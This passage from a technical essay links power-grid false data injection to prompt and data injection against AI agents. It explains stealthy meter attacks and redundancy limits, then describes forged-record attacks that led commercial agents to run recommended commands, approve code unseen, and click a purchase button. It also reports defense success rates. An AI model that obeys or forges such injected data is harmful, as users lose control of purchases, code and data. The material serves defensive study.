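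Random sampling is a common shortcut, and Mili and colleagues used a form of it in 1991. The software tries a limited number of random sets of readings and keeps the best result, which works if at least one set contains no bad readings. If a fifth of the readings are bad and there are ten unknowns, about one set in nine is clean. For a 300-bus network, which has 299 unknown angles, fewer than one set in 10²⁸ is clean, which is another reason to divide a large grid into parts.

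NP-hardness describes the worst case, and real networks may be easier. Irving's formulation gives each reading an on-off switch and leaves the search to a general-purpose solver, which can rule out many combinations without trying them. Irving's tests were small, but *Power System Steady-State Estimation Revisited* (2025) applies similar solvers to standard test networks using the full nonlinear equations. On networks with many faulty measurements, its errors were on average about a tenth of those from a standard method.

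### When every source reports many quantities

A related problem is to find the mean of long lists of numbers when some of the lists are false. Each source reports on every unknown, whereas a power meter reports one number. Taking the median of each entry separately is quick, but small errors add up. With 10,000 entries, the total error can be 100 times the error in a single entry. Deleting apparent outliers and averaging the rest doesn't solve the problem either. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) showed that various estimators of this kind have a breakdown point of at most 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of entries.

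For decades, the methods that resisted more corruption were too slow to use on long lists. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) recount in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that even this basic problem had no efficient solution until theoretical computer scientists found one. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2017) developed a version fast enough for real data. False lists can't pull the mean far in any direction without spreading the data out unusually in that direction, so the algorithm finds the direction of greatest spread, removes the lists that lie too far out along it and repeats until the spread looks normal.

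These methods tolerate a constant fraction of false lists, regardless of list length, without searching over subsets. But they require an assumption about how honest lists vary, to define how much spread is normal. Engineers can often justify such an assumption for meter noise, but it is much harder to justify for web pages written by strangers.

### What could carry over to text

Two of these ideas don't depend on numbers. One is to limit each source's influence. An agent comparing hotel prices could allow each website one vote, however long or forcefully worded its page is. The procedure that combines the sources has to impose this limit, as Huber's formula does with k. An agent that reads all the pages together in one context has no such limit.

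The other is to search for the largest consistent set, the largest group of sources that could all be true at once. The amount of computation this takes is a problem for grid engineers but would rarely be one here. A single price is only one unknown, and even for several connected facts, ten documents form only 1,023 possible groups. Deciding what counts as agreement is harder, because web pages have no known accuracy from which to set a tolerance. The agent would also need some reason to believe that the largest group is the true one, because an attacker with enough pages can make the false group the largest.

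## Coordinated false readings and the number of honest meters needed

Residual tests and robust estimators both depend on false readings disagreeing with true ones. A broken meter's reading usually does disagree, but an attacker who controls several meters can choose errors that fit the other readings. Liu and colleagues described in 2009 how to do this without changing any residual, in an attack they called false data injection, and published a fuller account in 2011. The attack works only if the attacker controls enough of the right meters, and counting those meters also shows how many false readings any method can detect or correct.

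### A change that leaves no residual

Suppose the true state is x, so the meters read z = Hx + e. The attacker picks any list of numbers c, one for each unknown, and adds Hc to the readings. The control center then receives

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

These are exactly the readings that working meters would have sent if the true state had been x + c. Least squares therefore returns x̂ + c instead of x̂, and the residuals are

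(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The right-hand side is what the residuals would have been without the attack. J and every normalized residual are also unchanged, so if the true readings would have passed the tests, the false ones pass too. The false readings still contain the ordinary noise, so they don't look suspiciously clean.

In the four-meter example, the true state is (2, 1) and working meters read 2, 1, 1 and 3. If the attacker chooses c = (1, 0), then Hc is (1, 0, 1, 1), so meters 1, 3 and 4 each rise by 1 and meter 2 stays the same. The readings become 3, 1, 2 and 4. Least squares gives (3, 1), and every residual is zero. The attacker could also choose c = (1000, 0), and the residuals would still be zero, although software that filters out impossible values might reject the readings.

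Better analysis of the same readings can't solve this problem. An estimator that returned (2, 1) for the readings 3, 1, 2 and 4 would be wrong whenever the true state was (3, 1). Engineers' methods for interacting errors don't help either because, as Liu and colleagues point out, they rely on the same alarm to detect errors. Exposing the attack requires information from outside the readings, such as prior knowledge of which states are likely.

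### How few meters it takes

The attacker has to falsify every meter for which Hc is not zero. On a power grid there are often few such meters, because each meter's reading depends only on the voltages near it. Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on five standard test networks with 9 to 300 buses. In every network, they found a hidden shift that required falsifying only four meters. On the 300-bus network, the search took about a tenth of a second on an ordinary PC.

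The layout of the grid explains why the number is so low. In the linear model, changing the voltage angle at one bus affects the power entering there, the power entering at each neighboring bus, and the flow on each connecting line, which these networks meter at both ends. Faking such a change at a bus with k neighbors, each on its own line, therefore takes 3k + 1 false readings, which is four for a bus with one neighbor and ten for a bus with three.

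The attacker usually needed 10 of the 1,122 meters in the 300-bus network to set one chosen variable to a chosen value. The hardest variables took fewer than 40 meters if every other variable had to stay the same, and at most 27 if the others could change.

An attacker who can't choose which meters to control needs many more. With a random 30 percent of the meters, the attacker could construct some hidden shift about 60 percent of the time in the 300-bus network, but only about 10 percent in a 118-bus network. Success is certain once the attacker controls more than m − n meters, where m is the number of meters and n the number of unknowns, because fewer than n honest readings then remain, too few to determine the state. In the four-meter example, any three meters are enough.

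The tests tolerate ordinary noise, so the added errors only need to be close to some hidden shift Hc. An exact shift can move the estimate by any amount. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker with too few meters for an exact shift can still move the estimate by a limited amount with an approximate one.

### What the attacker needs to know

Liu and colleagues concluded that the attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids", for three reasons. The attacker must know the grid's current configuration, but normally only the control center has it, and it changes often because of maintenance and unexpected outages. The attacker must also get past the meters' physical protection or alter the readings on their way to the estimator. The analysis also uses the linear model, which becomes inaccurate for large grids.

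The linear model was less of an obstacle than it might seem. In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) attacked real control-center software running a simulated 27-bus network. The software used the nonlinear equations and the largest normalized residual test, while the attack used a simplified linear model that ignored the grid's current operating state and differences in voltage magnitude.

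They targeted the flow on a line between two substations and needed seven false readings to hide a change in it. When they raised the target reading from −14.8 to 85.2 megawatts and adjusted the other six to match, the software estimated the flow at 86.7 megawatts and raised no bad-data alarm. The attack still worked with an error of 150 megawatts, more than half of the line's nominal 260. At 200 megawatts the estimator failed to reach a solution. When they falsified only the target reading, the software caught and removed it once the error exceeded about 30 megawatts.

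The larger attacks did leave traces elsewhere. The number of contingency analysis warnings rose from 2 to 27 at 150 megawatts. An alert operator might find that odd, but one who believed the warnings might try to correct a problem that did not exist.

Counting meters can also overstate the attacker's work. Teixeira and colleagues note that a single device usually collects all the readings in a substation. The seven readings came from five substations, so an attacker would have needed to break into only five devices.

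*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) suggests that the attacker may not need a detailed model of the grid. The combinations of readings that correspond to a possible state of the grid form a surface, and the residual test measures how far the actual readings are from it. An attacker who shifts the readings along the surface leaves them just as close to it, whether it is flat, as in the linear model, or curved, as in the nonlinear one. Past readings all lie near the surface, so an attacker with enough of them can learn its shape.

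Xiao and Weng trained a neural network to do this on six test networks with 14 to 200 buses, using 1,440 past sets of readings for each. They built in the general form of the power-flow equations but not the properties of the particular lines. A chi-square test that passes 95 percent of honest readings passed 95.1 percent of the falsified sets. The rate fell to 92.4 percent when they tripled the shift, because the network had learned the surface only approximately. The attack also became easier to detect when the attacker had less training data or controlled fewer meters. The attacker still has to obtain the past readings and alter the new ones, but lacking the blueprint is less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2011. Xiao and Weng conclude that grids need defenses beyond consistency tests.

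### The redundancy rule

The number d that limits robust estimators is the smallest number of meters whose loss leaves part of the state undetermined. It is also the fewest meters a hidden shift can change. If a shift from x to x + c changes only d meters, no remaining meter can distinguish the two states once those d are removed. In the four-meter example, d is 3, so every hidden shift changes at least three meters.

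Without noise, the software misses false readings only if some state fits all the readings, which means that the added errors equal Hc for some c. Errors in fewer than d meters can't have this form, so the software can always detect up to d − 1 false readings.

Correction is harder, because the software must also determine the true state. Suppose that at most s readings are false, and that two different states could each explain what the control center received. The received readings differ from the correct readings for each state on at most s meters, so the correct readings for the two states differ on at most 2s meters. But the correct readings for any two different states differ by Hc for some nonzero c, which means they differ on at least d meters. If s is less than d/2, these two conditions can't both hold, so only one state can explain the readings and the software can correct the false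 ones.

Beyond that point, the attacker can always defeat correction by choosing a shift that changes the readings of exactly d meters and falsifying half of them, rounding up. The false state then fits the readings at least as well as the true one.

*On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) proves both limits and shows that correcting a given number of errors takes as much redundancy as detecting twice that number. It also shows that when measurements are noisy, small false readings can pass the test, but if there are fewer than d of them, they can move the estimate only by an amount proportional to the noise.

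Error-correcting codes work by the same arithmetic. Suppose a sender transmits 000 to mean zero and 111 to mean one. The two valid messages differ in three places, so the receiver can correct one wrong digit by majority vote. Alternatively, the receiver can treat any mixed message as an error, which detects up to two wrong digits but corrects none. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation*, apply this idea to sensors. The correct readings for each state play the part of a valid message, and d is the smallest number of places in which two of these messages differ. If the state can be worked out from any θ of the p sensors, but not from every smaller group, then

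d = p − θ + 1

With four meters, any two of which determine the state, this again gives 3.

Mishra and colleagues also give an example of a tie. Any two of the five sensors determine the state, so d is 4, and an attacker falsifies two of them. The resulting readings fit one state if sensors 4 and 5 are false and another if sensors 2 and 3 are false, so there is no way to tell from the readings which pair the attacker falsified.

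In each test grid, Liu and colleagues found a hidden shift that changes the readings of only four meters, so d is at most 4. By the rule, no method can be guaranteed to correct more than one false reading if the attacker chooses the most vulnerable meters, even in a grid with 1,122 meters.

The rule is simplest when every source reports the same quantity. If five websites independently list a hotel's price, a different true price would change all five listings, so d is 5. An agent could detect up to four false listings and correct up to two by majority vote.

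An attacker on the web also needs less knowledge than one on a grid. To make false meter readings agree, the grid attacker needs at least an approximate model of how the readings depend on one another, while the web attacker only has to write the same false price on each page.

### When an honest meter looks faulty

The difference between detecting and correcting errors matters because the usual software is meant to do both. The table shows what happens in the four-meter example as the attacker gains control of more meters. The true state is (2, 1), and each false reading is 4 too high.

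| False meters | Readings received | J | Normalized residuals | Meter removed | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 1, 5, 3 | 21.3 | 3.27, 3.27, 4.62, 0 | 3 | (2, 1) |
| 1 and 3 | 6, 1, 5, 3 | 21.3 | 3.27, 3.27, 0, 4.62 | 4 | (6, 1) |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 6, 1, 5, 7 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | None | (6, 1) |

With one false reading, the software removes the right meter and recovers the true state. With three, it sees nothing wrong.

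The case of two false readings is the most deceptive. The alarm goes off, but the software deletes the honest meter 4, as it did when accidental errors in meters 1 and 3 matched. The remaining readings fit the false state (6, 1) perfectly, so the operator sees what looks like a successful repair of a single fault. J is also the same as when only meter 3 was false, so the operator can't use the strength of the alarm to tell the two cases apart.

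An attacker can cause this failure deliberately, and more extreme false readings don't expose the attack. The normalized residual of meter 4 grows in proportion to the errors, so larger errors make the honest meter look more faulty.

Searching for the largest consistent set would still choose the false state, because it requires only one bad meter and the true state requires two. The software can instead stop after the alarm and leave the readings unrepaired until someone has checked the meters. With d equal to 3, engineers can either correct one false reading automatically or reliably detect two, but not both. An agent faces the same choice when sources disagree. It can drop the outlier and continue, or tell the user about the disagreement.

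### Sensors that report over time

So far the software has used one set of readings at a time. It can learn more from each sensor if it also knows how the state changes from one moment to the next. Suppose three sensors track the position of a train moving at a constant but unknown speed. One reading gives only the train's position, but two successive readings from the same sensor also give its speed.

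Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system s-sparse observable if its state can still be determined after any s sensors are removed. They proved that software can correct for s attacked sensors if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable. This is the same redundancy rule, but it counts each sensor once, however many readings it sends. They assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, but do not restrict what those sensors report or when.

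In the train example, any one of the three sensors is enough to determine the state, so the system tolerates the removal of any two. The software can therefore correct for one attacked sensor. Taking measurements for longer wouldn't raise that number. If half or more of the sensors are under attack, removing twice as many would leave none, so no system can meet the condition.

Wei Liu (2025) argues in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* that this limit is too conservative. (This is not the Yao Liu of the power grid study.) The method removes different groups of sensors in turn and calculates a candidate state from the rest. Each group has one more sensor than the number under attack, so some groups include every attacked sensor. Removing any of those groups leaves only honest sensors, which give the true state. If the other candidates differ from one another, the true state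 is the one that repeats.

Liu demonstrates this with six sensors, four of them under attack. The method removes five sensors at a time, so each candidate state comes from a single sensor. The two honest sensors both give the correct state, while the four attacked sensors give four different wrong ones. The method therefore finds the correct state even though most of the sensors are under attack.

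The method works in the example because the attacked sensors have unrelated errors. If two of them had pointed to the same false state, it would have tied with the true one, and if all four had, it would have had twice as much support. Liu recognizes that the method fails if the attacker can make enough false candidates match, but considers this very hard because the attacker would have to know the system's equations and solve for suitable errors. Attackers who inject false data into a power grid are assumed to be able to do this. Liu also gives a condition under which the method succeeds whatever the attacker does, but that condition can be met only when fewer than half of the sensors are under attack.

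The limit of one-half therefore still holds against attackers who coordinate. The 2025 result shows that estimation can still succeed when most sources are false, if their errors are unrelated. The same should be true of web pages. Two pages that independently give the same price are good evidence against four pages with four different outdated prices, but not against four that someone has edited to show the same false price.

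### Protected meters

Adding meters makes hidden shifts harder, but it can't rule them out while the attacker can falsify any meter. Teixeira and colleagues calculated how many readings an attacker would have to falsify to change each measurement in their network without detection. About a third of the measurements required falsifying only three or four readings. Another third required six to ten, and the rest required more than 20 or were impossible to change. When they repeated the calculation as if the utility had installed every possible meter, the numbers rose, but an attacker could still change every measurement that had been vulnerable before.

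Some attacks were impossible because Teixeira and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not tamper with certain values the software treats as known. For example, no net power enters the network at a bus with no generator and no customers, so the software can use zero as a reading without a meter. A well-protected physical meter would provide the same defense.

A hidden shift can't change a protected reading, so the entries of Hc for the protected meters must all be zero. If the protected meters alone determine the state, only c = 0 leaves all their readings unchanged. The attacker then can't make a hidden shift, even by controlling every other meter.

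In the four-meter example, protecting meters 2 and 4 is enough. Together they measure x2 and x1 + x2, so any change in the state would change at least one of them. If only meter 4 is protected, the attacker can choose c = (1, −1), which raises x1 and lowers x2 by the same amount. The readings become 3, 0, 3 and 3. Meter 4 hasn't changed, and all four readings fit the false state (3, 0).

The software also has to know which meters are protected. With the readings 6, 1, 5 and 3, the usual test would remove meter 4 even if it were protected. If the software can't remove meters 2 and 4, it removes meter 1 instead. The remaining readings still fail the test, so it also removes meter 3 and arrives at the true state, (2, 1).

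Complete protection is expensive on a large grid. Determining n unknowns takes at least n readings, so the 300-bus network would need about 300 protected readings, or more than a quarter of its 1,122 meters. Protected meters can also break down. If a utility secures only the minimum number, the software has no spare protected readings to check them against and must rely on unprotected meters to detect the fault.

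An agent looking up a single price has only one unknown, so one source that the attacker can't alter would be enough. If the hotel's own website is such a source, the agent can use its price. The booking sites might still reveal an honest mistake on the hotel's page, but they add no protection against an attacker. An agent that acts on several facts would need a trusted source, or a trusted combination of sources, for each one.

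## Text that changes the reader or forges its own source

Counting honest and false meters works only because a false meter just sends a number into a fixed calculation, and the control center knows which meter sent it. But a web page or email can change how a model treats everything else it reads, and it can contain text that looks like messages from other people.

### A reading that changes the calculation

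In the least-squares formula, x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, engineers set the measurement model H and the weights W in advance, and the meters supply only z. In an agent, the model that weighs the sources also reads them, so a source's text can affect the weights. Suppose an agent checks five websites, of which four list a hotel room at $140 and one lists it at $90. The median is $140, and an attacker would need to control three of the five sites to move it to an arbitrary price. But if text on the fifth page leads the model to disregard the others, the weights are in effect 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the answer is $90, so the attacker needs to control only one site. Retrieving more accurate pages wouldn't help, because the model would disregard those too.

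Text can also change H, the agent's understanding of what the other sources mean. A false page might state that the booking sites quote prices in a different currency. But an honest page might explain that those sites leave out a resort fee, so an agent can't ignore everything one source says about another.

An instruction to forward the user's inbox goes further and replaces the question, so a better way of combining prices is no protection.

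Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, give a formal definition of instruction injection. I stands for the instructions from the developer and the user. The data that the agent has gathered has a trusted part, D_T, such as the sender's address supplied by the email service, and an untrusted part, D_U, such as the body of the email. The attacker embeds some text, D_A, in the untrusted part, which gives D_U ‖ D_A. The injection succeeds if

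LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

The model's output is almost the same as if the attacker's text had been part of the instructions. The equivalent on a power grid would be a meter reading that rewrote the estimation software.

### A reading that forges its source

In data injection, the model mistakes the attacker's text for trusted data. Choi and colleagues define success as

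LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The instructions are the same on both sides, so the agent still does what the user asked, but with false information about where its data came from.

An attacker can forge a source because the model receives trusted and untrusted data in one stretch of text. When software fetches an email, it writes out the sender, subject and body as labeled fields, with punctuation marking where each begins and ends. The attacker controls the body and can make part of it look like the start of another message, with one of the user's contacts as the sender, so the model treats the one email as two.

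Attacks on databases have long used misplaced punctuation in a similar way. These attacks work only if the punctuation is exactly right, and software can defeat them by marking any punctuation in the attacker's text as ordinary characters. A language model has no exact rules for reading structure, and Choi and colleagues found that it often accepts punctuation a conventional program would reject.

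Forged labels undermine any method that counts sources. With five independent listings, an agent should be able to correct two false ones by majority vote. But the fifth page might list the room at $90 and also contain what look like four more search results, each from a different booking site and each at $90. The model then sees nine listings, five of them false, and a majority vote gives $90. An attacker who controls one page can invent enough sources to outvote the honest ones.

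A trusted source is no safer than any other if the model identifies it by its label, which an attacker can forge. An attacker who can't alter the hotel's own website can still write a page that seems to include a result from it. The equivalent on a grid would be a broken meter sending readings labeled as coming from a protected one.

Choi and colleagues attacked several commercial agents with forged data. Web agents often work from a simplified list of a page's buttons and text, in which each item has a number. In one attack, a product review imitated the entry for a harmless button but gave it the purchase button's number. An agent asked to summarize the reviews then clicked the purchase button and bought the product. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which identifies page elements by random codes that an attacker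 can't predict.

Two other attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In the first, a stranger's comment on a software project included a fake reply from the project's maintainer, and the agent ran the command it recommended. In the second, the description of a proposed code change contained a fake record of the agent fetching the code and finding it harmless, and the agent approved the change without looking at the real code. All three agents asked the user for permission first, but they based their explanation on the forged data, so the action looked safe. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

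### How often forged data succeeds

Choi and colleagues first tested six models outside an agent: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The 157 test cases covered seven kinds of data, including emails, calendar events and web pages. Each case asked a simple question, such as who wrote the first comment, and the attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's data.

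When the data was in JSON, a common format for structured records, the attacks succeeded 31.3 to 43.3 percent of the time, depending on the model. On web-page data, the range was 33.3 to 100 percent, with 100 percent for both OpenAI models. For GPT-5.2, replacing the usual quotation marks in the JSON attacks with curly quotes or even dollar signs made little difference. Completeness mattered more, as stray false fields succeeded only 11.8 to 20 percent of the time across the models. The models therefore seem to respond to whether a forged record looks whole.

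The second test used GPT-5.2 as an agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates work such as banking and email. It compared 935 existing instruction injections with 108 new data injections. With no added defense, the instruction injections succeeded 0.2 percent of the time and the data injections succeeded 49.1 percent of the time. The success rate for instruction injections stayed between 0 and 0.7 percent under every defense, but the rate for data injections went as high as 50 percent.

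| Defense | How it works | Success rate of data injection |
|---|---|---|
| No added defense | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Screens incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Has another model check that actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the task before reading untrusted data | 40.7% |
| Random tags | Adds an unpredictable code to the name of each field | 28.7% |
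| CaMeL, no policies | Has one model plan and another read untrusted text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from and restricts its use | 23.1% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against a set of permissions | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks the indirect influence of untrusted data | 0% |

The defenses at the top of the table check for the wrong thing. Prompt Guard caught 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the data injections, which contain no suspicious commands. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the 108 data injections through because the agent's actions fit the user's request. It flagged the other 14 for human review but identified the real problem in only one of those.

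All six models date from the second half of 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The attacker also has to know how the agent formats its data, which is often easy to learn because many tools are open source or run on the user's own computer.

### What developers report

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites OpenAI figures from October 2026 showing that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 97.13 percent of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05 percent of the direct attacks generated by OpenAI's automated attacker, and more often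 when attacks came through tools and outside content. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The success rate of injections against Claude Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for the model reported no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 percent. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6 percent. The attempts were therefore far from independent, probably because some test scenarios were much easier to attack than others.

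Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card of June 2026, reports that attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41 percent of the time against a later model, Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09 percent against Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker revises the text in response to the defense, and each scenario allowed 200 attempts. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on an outside benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since these tests.

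Adaptive attacks matter because a defense can learn to recognize familiar wording without stopping a determined attacker. Wang and colleagues reviewed research up to October 2025 and found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated search to generate text that worked. Researchers were still testing defenses mainly against handwritten templates, which Wang and colleagues thought created a false sense of security. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that AgentDojo and the other benchmarks they examined still use only fixed attacks. The near-zero rates for instruction injection in Choi and colleagues' study come from AgentDojo, so they are good evidence of resistance to known attacks but weaker evidence of resistance to new ones.

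### Instructions close to the user's own task

Many tests use injections unrelated to the user's request, such as an order to advertise a product in the middle of a summary. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, suspected that models had learned to reject obvious changes of subject but would still accept smaller changes. They tested what they call near-target injections, whose intended result looks like a normal answer with something wrong in it. A workshop announcement might give the starting time as 11 a.m. instead of 10, or include the organizer's private phone number.

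Gong and colleagues wrote the injections before testing and used the same ones on seven models, with three attempts for each task. They counted an attack as successful if at least one attempt worked, and excluded errors that the model also made without the injection. The table shows results for four of the models on language tasks, which included answering questions, summarizing documents and completing code.

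| Model | Unrelated injections | Near-target, incorrect answer | Near-target, harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |

Near-target injections did better against all seven models, including Meta-SecAlign, whose developers trained it to resist prompt injection. The pattern also held for agents on AgentDojo, where the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 2.3 percent with unrelated injections to 32.4 percent with injections that aimed for an incorrect result. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, which checked for a particular tool call in the near-target tests and for a change in the simulated environment in the others.

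Some of the measured successes are doubtful, because human experts who checked a sample of the language-task results found that about 9 percent of the answers marked incorrect were not wrong. The experts agreed with the automated judge 91 to 93 percent of the time. Gong and colleagues also ran the models with little or no reasoning and no added defenses. These details affect the exact rates but are unlikely to explain a rise from 0.4 to 33 percent.

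The attacker in these tests could only add text, so the correct starting time was still in the document, next to an instruction to state a different one. In grid terms, the true reading was available, but the estimator discarded it because of an instruction elsewhere in the text. An independent copy of the announcement could expose the wrong time, but not the problem with the added phone number, which might be accurate and does harm because it is published.

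### Keeping the labels outside the text

The software that fetches an email has a record of who sent it and that it is a single email. The agent loses this information when the software writes it as labels in the same text as the email's content, leaving the model to work out which is which. Several defenses are designed to preserve this information.

One defense is to mark the genuine labels with a random code. For JSON data, Choi and colleagues added six random characters to each field name and told the model to trust only fields with the right code. Attacks then succeeded at most 3 percent of the time, even if the attacker guessed the code. On web-page data, random codes reduced the rate to zero, but it returned to between 60 and 100 percent when the attacker guessed the code. The method also needs data with named fields or numbered elements, so it doesn't work for ordinary prose.

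Random codes were less effective in the full agent test, where 28.7 percent of the attacks still succeeded. In most of these, the attacker added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, an agent adding up transactions included a false payment in the total even though the payment had the wrong code. Counting how many sources agree is the same kind of task, so random codes may stop an attacker from impersonating a particular source but not from adding votes.

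Another approach is to remove suspicious punctuation from untrusted text. This stopped most attacks but also damaged web addresses, file paths and other legitimate content. On JSON data, models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85 percent to 68–72 percent.

A more reliable method is to have conventional software handle the labels instead of the model. The software can store each item's origin separately and keep that record with the item as the agent uses it. If the software also counts the sources, an email that looks like two messages still counts as one. The model must then read each email separately, or the software can't trace an answer to the email it came from.

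Tracking origins well is difficult. Choi and colleagues found a bug in the normal version of CaMeL that dropped the label whenever a model extracted a value from untrusted text, so the system treated the value as safe. Labels can also be too coarse. Software that records only a web page's address can't distinguish between the hundreds of people whose comments may appear on the page. Even a correct label shows only where a statement came from, so the statement may still be false.

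### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Other designs limit what a model can do once injected instructions have misled it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so their six patterns restrict what an agent can do.

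The strictest pattern lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions but never shows it the results. A customer service bot built on this pattern might send a link to the user's last order. Outside text can't influence a model restricted this way, but the model also can't compare hotel prices, because it would have to read them.

In a looser pattern, the agent writes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to a manager, the agent commits to reading the calendar and then emailing that one person. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or a step, but it can still change what the email says.

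In the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that can't use tools. If the quarantined model finds an address in an email, for example, conventional software stores it under a placeholder name. The privileged model can then direct a message to the placeholder without reading the address itself.

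CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) extends this idea. The privileged model writes a short program for the task, and conventional software runs it. The software can also enforce policies, such as allowing a calendar invitation only if every invitee is trusted.

For the hotel booking, such a program would read the price on each site, select the lowest and book that room. A malicious page could no longer make the agent forward the user's inbox, because the program has no step for sending email. The page could still report a false price, so the design turns an instruction injection into something more like a false meter reading, which other sources can contradict. This holds only if the quarantined model reads each page separately, because a page read alongside others can still change how the model interprets them.

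Forged data can also get past the division of labor. Without policies, CaMeL let 25 percent of the data injections succeed, because the quarantined model extracted the wrong values and the program used them. The strict version of CaMeL stopped all of them but completed only 36.5 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 percent for the undefended agent. Task completion was 83.3 percent with random codes and 81.4 percent with Progent, but both gave weaker protection than strict CaMeL.

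A fixed plan also fails when the agent needs to respond to what it finds. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a program stops halfway through because a piece of software is missing, and an agent that can't revise its plan has to give up. Benchmarks can miss this problem. They report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a new plan or new permissions. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of tasks in which the agent must act on what it reads, such as following a configuration file. None of the eight defenses they tested combined strong, explainable security with high usefulness and speed. Some had looked effective on other benchmarks only because they blocked information that real tasks need.

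Letting the agent revise its plan gives untrusted text a way to influence its actions again. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a separate model approve each revision, seeing only a short, structured description of the change and never the raw text that prompted it. This gives an attacker much less room to manipulate the decision.

Some decisions would still be difficult for a model that no text could manipulate. Xiang and colleagues describe a coding agent that reads advice to install a software package that seems relevant to the user's problem but is malicious. Installing packages may be a normal part of the job, and the label on the advice may be correct. The agent needs another source, or a person who knows, to find out whether the advice is true.

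## Reading documents separately and combining the answers

Comparing sources is useful only if a false one can't change how the model reads the others. Isolated reading is one way to ensure this. The model answers the question from each document, or small group of documents, without seeing the rest, and conventional software then combines the answers. If one page contains an instruction to ignore every other website, the answers from those websites stay the same, and a page that contains five fake search results still contributes only one answer.

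Most work on this idea concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the web or a database for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model. An ordinary RAG system puts all the passages in one prompt.

### Counting keywords

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a system named RobustRAG. Like Huber's estimator, it limits how much any one source can contribute to the result. For short answers, it works as follows:

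1. Software splits the retrieved passages into groups. By default, each group is a single passage.
2. The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
3. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. A word that one answer repeats fifty times still counts once.
4. Software discards the keywords that appear in too few answers. The threshold is a fifth of the number of answers given, or three if that is smaller.
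5. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, listed alphabetically, without seeing any of the passages.

Software counts keywords instead of whole answers because two answers can agree without matching word for word, as "Central" and "The nearest station is Central" do.

Suppose an agent is looking for the train station nearest to a hotel. It retrieves ten passages, including one from an attacker's page that has displaced the lowest-ranked honest passage. Of the nine honest passages, five name Central, one from an outdated page names Harbor, and three don't mention a station. The malicious passage names Airport. Seven passages have produced an answer, so the threshold is 1.4. A keyword must therefore appear in at least two answers to be kept, and only Central does.

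The attacker does better to support the outdated page by putting Harbor in the malicious page too. That keyword then appears twice, and the final prompt lists both Central and Harbor. The prompt leaves out the vote counts, five for Central and two for Harbor, so the model can't use them.

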